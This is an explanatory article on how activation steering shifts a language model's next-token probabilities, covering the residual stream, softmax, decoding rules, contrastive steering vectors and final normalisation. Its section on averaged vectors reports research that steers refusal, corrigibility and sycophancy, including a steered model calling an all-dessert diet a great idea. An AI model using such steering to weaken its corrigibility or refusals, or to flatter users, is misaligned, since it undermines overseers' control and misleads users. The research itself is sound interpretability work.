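# How activation steering changes a language model's next-token probabilities, and why it still works under greedy decoding

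## How a language model turns its internal state into a token

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by adding a fixed direction to the model's internal state while it runs. It doesn't change the model's weights or the prompt. Researchers have used it to shift how readily a model refuses requests and how truthful its answers are, as Billa recounts in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026). Its effect on the text depends on how the model turns that internal state into a token, a process that is the same with or without steering.

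A language model produces text in tokens. A token may be a word, a piece of a word, a punctuation mark or a space, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) has 50,257 tokens, and Google's Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, has about 256,000. At each step, the model runs the text so far through its network and gives every token in the vocabulary a score. This run is called a forward pass. A separate decoding rule then uses the scores to pick one token and appends it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on randomness in AI systems, describes generation as this same loop.

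### From the text to a final vector

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers, which omit the separate encoder that the original transformer used for translation. A forward pass begins by looking up each token's row in an embedding matrix. That row, a list of d numbers, becomes the starting vector at the token's position. The width d is 1,600 in the largest GPT-2, 2,304 in Gemma-2-2B and 4,096 in the 32-layer model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines.

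The vector at each position then passes through the layers, and every layer changes it by addition. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave this running total the name it now has, the residual stream. In the field's shorthand a layer "reads" from the stream and "writes" to it. What happens numerically is that the layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back in. A layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, also known as a feed-forward network), and *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) writes their joint effect in a form equivalent to

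h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

where h(ℓ) is the stream after layer ℓ, a(ℓ) is what attention adds and m(ℓ) is what the MLP adds. The MLP computes its part from a stream that already includes a(ℓ).

Attention moves information between positions. For each position, it computes weights over that position and all earlier ones, takes a weighted average of vectors derived from their residual streams, and adds the result to that position's stream. In Hydari and Iqbal's toy example, the three-token text "refund order please", the last position puts 44% of its weight on "order", 31% on "refund" and 25% on itself. Real models run many of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel in every layer.

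The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a non-linear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to width d. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each unit in the middle of the MLP as responding to some pattern in the stream and adding its own fixed vector in proportion to how strongly it responds.

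Modern models normalise the input to each attention block and each MLP, but not the stream itself. So the final vector at a position is the token's embedding plus everything the layers added. Elhage and colleagues point out that anything added to the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it. They saw hints that some MLP units and attention heads remove information by adding its negative.

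The model predicts the next token from its internal state at the last position only. Attention in these models lets each position use information from itself and earlier positions, so the last position is the only one with access to the entire text.

### From the final vector to logits

Two operations remain in the network. The first is the final normalisation, which rescales the last residual-stream vector. The older version, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the vector's d numbers, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds a learned constant. Llama 2 and many later models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square:

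RMSNorm(h) = γ ⊙ h / √(mean of hᵢ²)

Here γ is the vector of learned weights, one per coordinate, and ⊙ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. This step gives every vector length √d, regardless of its original length, before multiplying it by γ.

The second operation is multiplication by the unembedding matrix W, which has one row of d numbers for each token in the vocabulary:

z = W·Norm(h)

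The result z has one entry per token, called a logit. Each logit is the dot product of the normalised vector and that token's row, so a token scores high when the vector points in a similar direction to its row. Of the two, only the vector depends on the text. Some models also add a learned constant for each token.

Hydari and Iqbal give an example small enough to check by hand. Their imaginary customer-support model has d = 2 and four possible next tokens. Its final vector, after normalisation, is (1.0, 0.5). The row for `lookup_order` is (2.0, 1.0), which gives a logit of 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. The same calculation gives 1.35 for `escalate_case` (including a learned constant of 0.1), 1.0 for `ask_clarify` and −1.0 for `deny_request`.

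The residual stream is a sum, so a logit is nearly a sum too. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues write the logit as one contribution from the embedding, one from each attention head and one from each MLP, each multiplied by the unembedding matrix. This split is exact only if one holds the final normalisation's divisor fixed, because that divisor depends on the whole vector.

### From logits to probabilities

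Logits can be negative and don't add up to anything in particular. Softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p(t) = exp(z_t/T) / Σ exp(z_u/T)

The sum in the denominator runs over every token u in the vocabulary. T is the temperature, a number that the user sets and that divides all the logits before the exponentials. At T = 1 the formula uses the logits as the network produced them. A higher temperature flattens the distribution and a lower one sharpens it. Hydari and Iqbal calculate the probabilities in their four-token example at three temperatures:

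| Token | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `lookup_order` | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| `escalate_case` | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| `ask_clarify` | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| `deny_request` | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

These probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding the same number c to every logit multiplies each exponential and the denominator by exp(c/T), so the factor cancels. For example, logits of 12.5, 11.35, 11.0 and 9.0 would give exactly the same probabilities as those in the table above.

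A token's logit alone is therefore a poor guide to its probability. If the logit of `escalate_case` rises by 1 while that of `lookup_order` rises by 3, the probability of `escalate_case` at T = 1 falls from 0.202 to about 0.041.

A cleaner quantity is the log-odds of two tokens, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The denominator of softmax is the same for both, so it drops out:

log(p(a)/p(b)) = (z_a − z_b)/T

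At T = 1 the log-odds are just the difference of the two logits. For `lookup_order` against `escalate_case` that is 2.5 − 1.35 = 1.15, and exp(1.15) is about 3.2, which matches the ratio of 0.637 to 0.202. No other token in the vocabulary enters the calculation. In terms of the network's internals, and leaving aside any learned constants, the difference is

z_a − z_b = (w_a − w_b)·Norm(h)

where w_a and w_b are the two tokens' rows in the unembedding matrix. A comparison between two tokens therefore comes down to how far the final vector points along one particular direction, the difference between their rows.

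Researchers use such differences to find out why a model gave one word a higher probability than another. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, traced the logit difference between "has" and "have" in the smallest GPT-2 to the input words. In their example, the higher logit for "has" depended on the noun "report", the head of the sentence's subject, which is the word the verb should agree with.

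### Reading the stream before the last layer

The residual stream has the same width at every layer, so nothing prevents one from applying the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix to it early. This is the logit lens. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, and the formula is the one above with an intermediate vector in place of the last:

p_ℓ = softmax(W·Norm(h(ℓ)))

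Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) note in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that this amounts to setting the remaining layers' additions to zero.

In GPT-2, the lens often showed nonsense in the earliest layers, then words of roughly the right type, then something close to the final prediction well before the last layer. After "GPT-3, an aut", for instance, "oreceptor" ranked highest at an intermediate layer and "oregressive" ranked highest in later layers. Sometimes the final prediction appeared very late. In a passage that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", the second "plasma" ranked highest only in the last few layers, even though the word could be copied from earlier in the text.

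Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens worked less well on other models. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top token was often the input token itself in more than half the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it systematically favoured some tokens over others until the very end of the network. Layers at different depths may represent the same thing differently, while the unembedding matrix fits only the final representation. The tuned lens, which they developed to address this, applies a learned correction for each layer before the unembedding, and it predicted the final output better than the logit lens did.

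The stream can also contain information that the logit lens doesn't show. Billa tested Gemma-2-2B on five families of simple prompts, such as "Paris is the capital of". Up to layer 15 of 26, the logit lens never ranked the right answer first in any family. Yet for sequences like the days of the week, a small network that Billa trained to adjust the stream before unembedding recovered the answer more than 90% of the time by layer 5. A trained probe may compute part of the answer itself, so this result suggests that the information was recoverable but doesn't prove that the model was using it. Conversely, *PatchLens* (2026) cautions that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10. The lens gives a rough measure of how the stream lines up with the vocabulary at one layer.

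### From probabilities to one token

A decoding rule determines how the next token is chosen from the logits. The simplest rule is greedy decoding, which involves no random draw and always picks the token with the highest logit. This is also the most probable token, because softmax preserves the order of the logits. In practice, "temperature zero" means greedy decoding, because the softmax formula would divide by zero at T = 0 and software uses greedy decoding instead.

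The software can instead sample the token. It lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, generates a pseudo-random number, and takes the token whose stretch contains that number. In the example at T = 1, `lookup_order` covers the stretch from 0 to 0.637 and `escalate_case` covers 0.637 to 0.839, so the software picks `escalate_case` if it draws 0.7.

Users often shorten the list of candidate tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, drops the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold p, then rescales in the same way. With p = 0.8 and T = 1, the first two tokens in the example are enough (0.637 + 0.202 = 0.839), and their rescaled probabilities are about 0.76 and 0.24.

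Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, proposed top-p after finding that GPT-2 repeated itself endlessly when they searched for the most probable continuation, and produced gibberish when they sampled from the whole vocabulary. Sampling failed because the small probabilities of tens of thousands of unlikely tokens add up to a sizeable chance of picking a bad one. Models have since improved, and those quality comparisons are now mostly of historical interest, but *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, still defines top-p the same way.

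The order of these operations is easy to check in working software. The documentation of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, sets out what its sampler does with the logits it receives from the network. Leaving out some bookkeeping, a step of generation goes like this:

1. The network completes its forward pass and produces the logits for the last position.
2. The sampler applies any adjustments to individual tokens, such as a ban on certain words, a fixed bonus for a chosen token or a penalty for repetition.
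3. If the request is greedy, the sampler returns the token with the highest logit.
4. Otherwise it divides the logits by the temperature.
5. It applies top-k or top-p, if the user has set them.
6. It draws a token at random from what remains.

vLLM treats any temperature below 0.00001 as greedy. The order within the list has some consequences of its own. Since temperature comes before top-p, it affects how many tokens survive the cut: with p = 0.8, the example keeps one token at T = 0.5 and three at T = 2.

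The larger divide is between the first step and all the others. By the time temperature or top-p comes into play, the network has finished its work for this token, and nothing in steps 2 to 6 reaches back to alter the logits it produced. The decoding rule influences the network only through the text, when the chosen token becomes part of the input to the next forward pass. Randomness, too, normally enters only at the draw. Hydari and Iqbal stress that the forward pass itself is deterministic: given the same text, weights and numerical conditions, it yields the same logits every time. (Commercial services don't always hold the numerical conditions fixed, so small variations do occur.)

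Steering changes the network's computation in step 1. Temperature, top-k and top-p come later and change how the software picks a token from the network's output.

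## How a contrastive steering vector is made and added

Steering adds one more vector to the residual stream, much as a layer adds its own output. At a chosen layer ℓ, the software replaces the stream h(ℓ) with

h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ) + α·v

where v is the steering vector and α, the steering strength, is a number that the user sets. Every later layer then computes from the altered stream. The addition takes a line or two of code, and most of the effort goes into finding a v that changes the intended behaviour. The usual method compares the model's activations (here, its residual-stream vectors) on two contrasting sets of text, which gives a contrastive vector:

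1. Choose positive texts that show the behaviour and negative texts that show its opposite or its absence.
2. Run the unsteered model on all of them.
3. Record the residual stream at one layer, at a chosen token position in each text.
4. Subtract the average negative activation from the average positive one. The result is v.
5. Multiply v by α.
6. Run the model on a new prompt and add α·v at the chosen layer as it generates.

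Steps 1 to 4 happen once, and the same vector can be reused for any number of prompts. A negative α steers the model in the opposite direction.

### One pair of prompts

The method began with a single pair of prompts. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, called their version Activation Addition and developed it mainly on the largest GPT-2 model. In their best-known example, the positive prompt is "Love" and the negative prompt is "Hate".

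The algorithm pads the shorter of the two contrasting prompts with spaces until both have the same number of tokens. It runs the model on each prompt and records the residual stream just before layer ℓ at every position. It then subtracts one set of activations from the other, which gives one vector per position. It multiplies these vectors by α, runs the user's prompt as far as layer ℓ, adds the vectors at the first few positions, and continues the forward pass. Given "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult, while the steered model wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

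The choice of negative prompt matters. When Turner and colleagues subtracted a blank instead of "Hate" from "Love", the continuation stayed hostile. This is only one example, and it used layer 10, whereas they found layer 6 best for the love vector. Still, a blank differs from "Love" in many ways unrelated to affection, and the subtraction keeps all of those differences. A blank was good enough for a plain topic such as weddings.

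A vector made from a single pair of prompts is unreliable. Turner and colleagues tried pairs until they found ones that worked, and published the most striking of three completions for each. When they repeated the examples on Llama-1-13B, the anger vector failed, and so did one meant to make the model say the Eiffel Tower is in Rome.

### An average over many pairs

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, replaced the single pair with hundreds. (The conference version lists the first author as Rimsky, so later papers cite it as Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024).) Each of their pairs is one multiple-choice question with two different answers. One question asks the model whether it consents to a change that would make it use more slang. The positive text ends with the letter for "Yes, I consent" and the negative text with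 the letter for "No". Everything before the letter is identical. They record the stream at the letter and average the differences:

v = (1/N) Σ (h₊,ᵢ − h₋,ᵢ)

Here N is the number of pairs, and h₊,ᵢ and h₋,ᵢ are the positive and negative activations for pair i. The vector equals the average positive activation minus the average negative one, hence the name "difference of means". Making such a vector took less than five minutes on one graphics processor.

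They tested seven behaviours on 50 new questions each. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, adding the vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or change) raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered it to 0.45. The sycophancy score, however, fell slightly whether they added or subtracted the sycophancy vector. The vectors also affected free-form answers. When asked about eating only dessert at every meal, the 7-billion-parameter model called it a great idea with the sycophancy vector added and advised against it with the vector subtracted.

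The difference of means is still the standard method. *Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025) uses it for character traits. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an automated procedure produces the two groups of activations from only a written description of the trait.

There is also a mathematical argument for using the mean. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, look for the single vector v that brings negative activations closest to their positive partners, by minimising the average squared distance ‖h₊ − h₋ − v‖². The derivative with respect to v is zero when v equals the average of h₊ − h₋, so the difference of means minimises this distance. However, the vector that brings the activations closest together may not be the one that changes behaviour most.

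Im and Li compared the difference of means with two other ways of extracting a vector from the same contrastive pairs. One takes the direction along which the differences between paired activations vary most (their first principal component), and the other uses the weights of a classifier trained to tell positive from negative activations. On multiple-choice questions about refusal, the difference of means raised the average probability of the target answer to 88%, compared with 79% for the classifier and 64% for the principal component. It did best on multiple-choice questions for all seven behaviours. On free-form answers, it did best for four behaviours and the classifier did best for the other three.

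### What the subtraction cancels

A simplified model shows what ends up in v. Suppose that each activation is a sum of separate parts:

h₊,ᵢ = sᵢ + b + k + e₊,ᵢ

h₋,ᵢ = sᵢ + e₋,ᵢ

The term sᵢ stands for everything the two texts in a pair share, such as the topic and the wording of the question. The behaviour itself contributes b. Any other difference that runs consistently through the whole set contributes k, and the e terms are the quirks of individual texts. Subtraction removes sᵢ. Averaging shrinks the quirks, roughly in proportion to 1/√N if they are independent from pair to pair. This leaves

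v ≈ b + k

Real activations don't split up so neatly, but this simplified model shows why hundreds of pairs work better than one, because averaging shrinks the quirks of individual pairs. Adding more pairs doesn't remove k, the unintended difference that all the pairs share. For example, if the refusals in a dataset are all shorter than the compliant answers, the vector will contain a component for length.

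Answer letters are a simple case. Suppose the positive text ends in "A" in a fraction p of the pairs and in "B" in the rest. The letters then contribute (2p − 1) times the difference between an "A" activation and a "B" activation. This contribution is zero with an even split, 4% of the full difference at 52%, and the full difference if every positive text ends in "A". Such a vector may favour a letter instead of a meaning, a problem discussed in a later section.

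In *AutoLexSteer*, Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) note that accidental differences can enter a vector, including differences in length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and the framing of the task. Their vectors push a model from one word towards a related one, such as from "treasury" to "bank". The model has to guess a word from the clues "money, finance, teller, account" in the positive prompt and "money, finance, bonds, reserve" in the negative prompt. The shared clues should cancel, leaving what distinguishes a bank from a treasury. The researchers generated 500 pairs of clue lists for each pair of words and kept about 130, after filtering out, among other things, lists that gave the answer away and pairs whose lengths differed by more than two tokens.

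### Which layer

Vectors from the early-middle layers have usually worked best. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and found the largest effect around layer 13 of 32 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion version. Im and Li also chose layer 13, while Wang and colleagues chose layer 11 of 32 for Llama-3.1-8B and layer 8 of 28 for Qwen-2.5-7B. In GPT-2, the wedding vector worked best at layer 6. More than 90% of completions steered there contained a wedding-related word, compared with about 2% without steering. A vector for conspiracy theories, a more abstract topic, worked better at layer 23.

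One reason not to record the vector at too early a layer is that the model must first compute the relevant distinction. When Panickssery and colleagues plotted the activations for their refusal pairs in two dimensions, the refusing and non-refusing answers overlapped at layer 9 but formed separate groups at layer 10. Two further experiments support this explanation. Turner and colleagues added the difference between the raw token embeddings of "Anger" and "Calm" at layer 20. This had at most a very small effect, although the difference recorded at layer 20 made the text noticeably angrier. Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison with their word vectors, using prompts that already suggested the target word. An automated judge scored the completions from 0 to 2 for how clearly they moved towards that word. The vectors recorded inside the network averaged 1.28, while embedding differences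 of the same length, added at the same layer, averaged 0.43.

Adding the vector at too late a layer also weakens its effect. When Panickssery and colleagues added the layer-13 vector at other layers, it worked even better at some earlier ones, but its effect dropped steeply around layer 17. They suggest that by that layer the model has already used the information for further processing.

### How strong

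The value of α means little without the length of v and the length of the stream it joins. A more informative quantity is the relative strength:

r = |α|·‖v‖ / ‖h(ℓ)‖

Turner and colleagues found that the "Anger" minus "Calm" vector added at layer 20 was nearly ten times as long as the residual stream vector at α = 10, a strength at which steering worked. They roughly estimated that steering contributed about 90% of the resulting vector and the prompt contributed the rest. A random vector of the same length changed the output noticeably but left it about as coherent as before, so GPT-2 can stay coherent after large additions, and an anger effect requires a particular direction. However, at α = 100, a vector for talking about weddings produced broken sentences.

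Steering strengths in different papers aren't directly comparable. Panickssery and colleagues rescaled their vectors to a common length across behaviours and mostly used α between −2 and 2, since larger values degraded the text. They didn't rescale across layers. The stream vector's length grows roughly exponentially from layer to layer, so the best layer at a fixed α may not be the best when α can vary. Im and Li's comparison allowed α up to 3 for every method, but the classifier's vector was much shorter than the difference of means and pointed in a similar direction, so part of the advantage of the difference of means may come from its length.

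*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that a fixed α also ignores how much of the behaviour is already present. In Im and Li's results, adding the difference of means lowered the target answer's average probability on questions where the unsteered model already preferred that answer. This happened for all seven behaviours, with drops of 7 to 53 percentage points. The vector represents the average step from a negative activation to a positive one, so adding it to an activation that starts on the positive side may overshoot. The method still came out ahead overall because of its large gains on the other questions.

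### Which positions

Researchers choose where to record the activations separately from where to add the vector. They commonly record at the last token, since it can draw on the whole text. Persona vectors are instead computed from activations averaged over all the tokens of a response. An average depends less on any one word, which matters when the examples are free-form answers of different lengths and no single token marks the behaviour.

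| Work | Recorded at | Added at |
|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | every position of a short prompt | first positions of the user's prompt |
| Panickssery and colleagues | the answer letter | every position after the user's prompt |
| Im and Li | the answer letter, or the last token of a written answer | generated tokens |
| Wang and colleagues | the last token of the prompt | the stream during generation |

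*Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) records activations at the last token and adds the vector at every position, including those in the prompt.

A vector added only to early prompt positions can affect the next token only through attention, when later positions draw on the altered ones. Adding the vector at every generated token also puts it directly into the stream that produces the logits. Panickssery and colleagues note that this repeated addition limits how large α can be before the text deteriorates.

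Turner and colleagues found that adding their vectors at later prompt positions steered the model more strongly, but that changing the last position reliably broke the syntax. This seems to conflict with the later methods, which change the last position at every step and still produce fluent text. The difference may be due to steering strength, since Turner and colleagues often multiplied the activation gap between their two prompts by 5 to 15, while the later work mostly uses 0.5 to 3 times an averaged gap. The models also differ, and none of these papers isolates the cause.

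### Vectors trained by gradient descent

The main alternative is to search for v directly, and it is older than the contrastive recipe. Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, started from a target sentence x and looked for the vector that makes the model most likely to produce it:

v = argmax Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, v)

The sum runs over the tokens of the sentence. They kept the model's weights fixed and used gradient descent to fit a separate v for each sentence. They tried adding v in several places, including at the embedding layer, after attention, after the MLP and just before the unembedding. Turner and colleagues describe the resulting control over the text as near-perfect.

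Later versions are trained to produce a behaviour instead of one sentence. Im and Li cite a 2024 method by Cao and colleagues that trains a vector to make desired responses more likely relative to undesired ones. This training optimises the output probabilities directly, whereas the contrastive recipe uses only internal activations, so its effect on the output has to be checked afterwards. However, the contrastive recipe needs only forward passes, while gradient descent requires many backward passes through the model for each new vector.

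## What an added direction does at the final normalisation and the unembedding

Most steering methods add their vector in a middle layer, and the layers after it transform the effect before it reaches the logits. The end of the network is a simpler place to start. If the software adds α·v after the last layer, only the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix remain, and one can calculate exactly what happens to every token. (Some researchers do steer there, with vectors that they train by reinforcement learning, as the next section describes.)

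### A vector added just before the unembedding

Suppose for now that the model has no final normalisation. Each logit is then the dot product of the final vector h and the token's row w_t in the unembedding matrix, and steering changes it to

z_t(α) = w_t·(h + α·v) = z_t(0) + α·(w_t·v)

The logit shift is α·(w_t·v). It is positive for tokens whose rows point in a similar direction to v, negative for those whose rows point the other way, and zero for those whose rows are perpendicular to v. The shift does not depend on h, so it is the same for every prompt.

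Putting the new logits into softmax at T = 1 gives the new probabilities:

p′(t) = p(t)·exp(α·w_t·v) / Σ p(u)·exp(α·w_u·v)

Steering multiplies each token's original probability by exp(α·w_t·v), and the denominator rescales the results so that they sum to one.

A model with d = 2 and three possible next tokens illustrates this. Its final vector is h = (−0.5, 2) and the steering vector is v = (1, 0), so w_t·v is the first component of w_t. The table gives each token's logit, with its probability in brackets.

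| Token | Row w_t | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "terrible" | (−1, 1) | 2.5 (0.63) | 1.5 (0.23) | 0.5 (0.04) |
| "lovely" | (1, 1) | 1.5 (0.23) | 2.5 (0.63) | 3.5 (0.88) |
| "okay" | (0, 0.5) | 1.0 (0.14) | 1.0 (0.14) | 1.0 (0.07) |

At α = 1, "terrible" and "lovely" swap places. The logit of "okay" stays the same, but its probability halves between α = 1 and α = 2 because "lovely" makes up a larger share of the total.

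The log-odds of token a against token b change by α·(w_a − w_b)·v, whatever the context. For "lovely" against "terrible" this is 2α, so steering at α = 1 multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4. The change in probability does depend on the context. Suppose the text so far is much more negative and the final vector is (−3, 2), so the three logits are 5, −1 and 1. At α = 1 the log-odds of "lovely" against "terrible" still rise by 2, from −6 to −4, but the probability of "lovely" rises only from 0.002 to 0.017. In the original context it rose from 0.23 to 0.63.

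So in this simplified case, steering gives each token a bonus or penalty that stays the same at every step. *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point and compares such a vector to a soft blacklist of words. But the vector is less flexible than a blacklist, because in Gemma-2-2B the 2,304 numbers in v determine the bonuses of all 256,000 or so tokens, and tokens with similar unembedding rows get similar bonuses.

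### LM-Steer

A fixed bonus can't make a word more likely in one context and less likely in another. Han and colleagues developed LM-Steer to remove this restriction. It leaves the residual stream alone and changes the rows of the unembedding matrix:

w′_t = w_t + ε·M·w_t

Here M is a learned matrix with d rows and d columns, and ε sets the strength. If c is the final vector after normalisation, the new logit is

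z′_t = z_t + ε·c·(M·w_t)

The shift now depends on c, and therefore on the text. In the three-token example, let M turn every row (a, b) into (0, a). A token's shift is ε times the second number in c times the first number in the token's row. For c = (−0.5, 2) and ε = 0.5, the shifts are −1, +1 and 0, the same as those from v at α = 1. M has no effect in a context where the second number in c is zero, and it makes "terrible" more likely where that number is negative.

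Changing the rows in this way gives the same logits as adding ε·Mᵀ·c to c, so the formula also describes steering with a vector that varies with the context. Han and colleagues' code adds this vector to c instead of changing the rows, which is faster and leaves the input embeddings untouched in models that use one matrix for both input and output.

Han and colleagues kept the model's own weights fixed and adjusted M to make texts with the desired style more likely under +ε. When they also had texts with the opposite style, they adjusted M to make those more likely under −ε. For the 762-million-parameter GPT-2, M has about 1.6 million entries, or 0.2% of the model's size.

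The main test of LM-Steer was whether it could make GPT-2 less toxic. The researchers sampled 25 short continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts and used an automated classifier to score their toxicity from 0 to 1. They then took the highest score for each prompt and averaged these scores across all prompts. In the smallest GPT-2, LM-Steer lowered this average from 0.527 to 0.296. The text also became less fluent. Its perplexity, a measure of how improbable it is under another language model, rose from 25.5 to 36.9.

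Han and colleagues also trained a soft blacklist, which learns one fixed bonus per token, so comparing it with LM-Steer shows how much the dependence on context matters. It mattered little for toxicity in the 762-million-parameter model. The toxicity score was 0.270 with the blacklist and 0.249 with LM-Steer, and the blacklist's text had the lower perplexity (18.3 against 28.3). The gap was wider for sentiment. When the aim was to continue a negative prompt positively, the blacklist succeeded 26% of the time and LM-Steer 41%, and the blacklist's perplexity was more than twice as high. The results differ plausibly because toxicity depends heavily on particular words. When the researchers split M into its strongest directions, the words most affected along several of them were insults such as "stupid" and "idiot".

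Han and colleagues also prove that LM-Steer can turn any distribution over sequences of limited length into any other. The proof has little bearing on real models, because they choose the model's vectors as well as M and use a separate dimension for every possible sequence. They expect the method to work poorly for anything beyond wording, such as persuasion that involves logical reasoning.

### What the final normalisation changes

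Real models normalise the final vector before the unembedding, so the simple formula needs a correction. Let r(α) be the root mean square of the numbers in h + α·v. RMSNorm divides by r(α) and multiplies by the learned weights γ, which gives

z_t(α) = w_t·(γ ⊙ (h + α·v)) / r(α)

The unsteered logit z_t(0) is the same expression with α = 0. Splitting the sum and substituting z_t(0) gives

z_t(α) = [r(0)/r(α)]·z_t(0) + α·w_t·(γ ⊙ v)/r(α)

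Steering therefore multiplies all the original logits by r(0)/r(α), as a temperature of r(α)/r(0) would. It also adds a shift that differs from token to token, which changing the temperature can't do. Because the rescaling multiplies every logit by the same positive number, only the shift can change the order of the tokens.

To see the size of the correction in the three-token example, set both learned weights to r(0), about 1.46, so that normalisation leaves the unsteered logits at 2.5, 1.5 and 1.0. At α = 1 nothing changes from the earlier table, because (0.5, 2) happens to be as long as (−0.5, 2). At α = 2 the vector is longer, and r(0)/r(α) is 0.82:

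| Token | Rescaled original logit | Shift | New logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "terrible" | 2.06 | −1.65 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| "lovely" | 1.24 | +1.65 | 2.89 | 0.83 |
| "okay" | 0.82 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.11 |

Without normalisation, "lovely" reached 0.88. Because r(α) also divides the shift, doubling α no longer doubles the effect, and the logits approach a limit for very large α.

The rescaling factor depends on the length of the added vector relative to h and on the angle θ between them. Writing ρ for the relative strength |α|·‖v‖/‖h‖ (to keep it apart from r(α)), the factor is

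r(0)/r(α) = 1/√(1 + 2ρ·cos θ + ρ²)

If α·v is half as long as h and perpendicular to it, the factor is 1/√1.25, or 0.89. This is equivalent to a temperature of 1.12, which flattens the distribution slightly. If α·v is half as long as h and points the opposite way, the factor is 2.

The comparison with temperature works best when v is perpendicular to h. If α·v is instead half of h, the original logits shrink to two thirds of their size, but the shift adds back the missing third, so nothing changes. RMSNorm removes any change that affects only the length of h. The part of v that lies along h therefore can't favour new tokens at this point in the network, although it does affect how much the rest of v changes the logits.

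With normalisation, the same vector no longer changes the log-odds by the same amount in every context. Adding v at α = 1 raises the log-odds of "lovely" against "terrible" by 2 in the original context, but by only 0.52 in the more negative context, where h = (−3, 2). Here, v points partly against h and shortens it from 3.61 to 2.83. Dividing by a smaller r(α) enlarges the existing lead of "terrible", which cancels much of the shift.

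LayerNorm works in nearly the same way. It first subtracts the mean from h + α·v, so adding the same number to every coordinate has no effect. The formula then holds for the centred vectors, with the standard deviation in place of the root mean square. LayerNorm also adds a learned constant at the end, and steering doesn't rescale the part of each logit that comes from this constant.

One way to reduce the variation between contexts is to scale the added vector to the stream. Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation*, use

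h′ = h + α·‖h‖·d

where d is a steering direction of length one. The relative strength is then α everywhere. At the final normalisation, the length of h would drop out of the formula completely, leaving only its direction. Lu and colleagues apply the rule in an earlier layer, with a direction that separates a reasoning model's quick, correct solutions from its other attempts. They gave one 8-billion-parameter model the beginnings of solutions from the group of other attempts, and steering raised the share that it completed correctly from 27% to 66%. They note that even a fixed vector's effect on the output depends on the state it joins and on the layers that follow.

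### Methods that control the angle or the length

Because RMSNorm removes an activation's length, some researchers now rotate the activation instead of adding a fixed vector to it. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) points out that Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 all apply RMSNorm before attention and the MLP. It argues that direction is therefore what matters, and that rotation is a more natural operation than addition.

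At the final normalisation, the difference between the two is smaller than it sounds. Adding α·v and then shrinking the result back to its original length gives the same logits as adding α·v alone, because RMSNorm would remove the extra length anyway. Rotating h towards v also produces a direction that addition could reach. If v has length one, θ is the angle between h and v, and θ′ is the desired angle, the required strength is

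α = ‖h‖·sin(θ − θ′)/sin θ′

Additive steering uses the same α in every context, so the final angle between h and v varies. In the three-token example, α = 2 turns h from 104° to 53° away from v. In the more negative context, the same α only turns it from 146° to 117°, and reaching 53° would take α = 4.5. A method with a target angle adjusts the size of the intervention to reach that angle, so it intervenes more strongly where h starts further from v.

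Earlier in the network, the stream's length does matter, because each later layer reads a normalised copy of the stream but adds its output to the stream itself. If steering makes the stream 1.2 times as long without changing its direction, the next attention block computes the same output as before, but that output changes the stream's direction less.

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested the effects of an activation's angle and length separately. They steered seven models of 1 to 70 billion parameters at three quarters of their depth, for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Before steering, they trained linear classifiers to detect these concepts from activations. The classifiers did about as well when every activation had the same length, and close to chance when given only the length. This suggests that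 an activation's direction carries nearly all the information about the concept.

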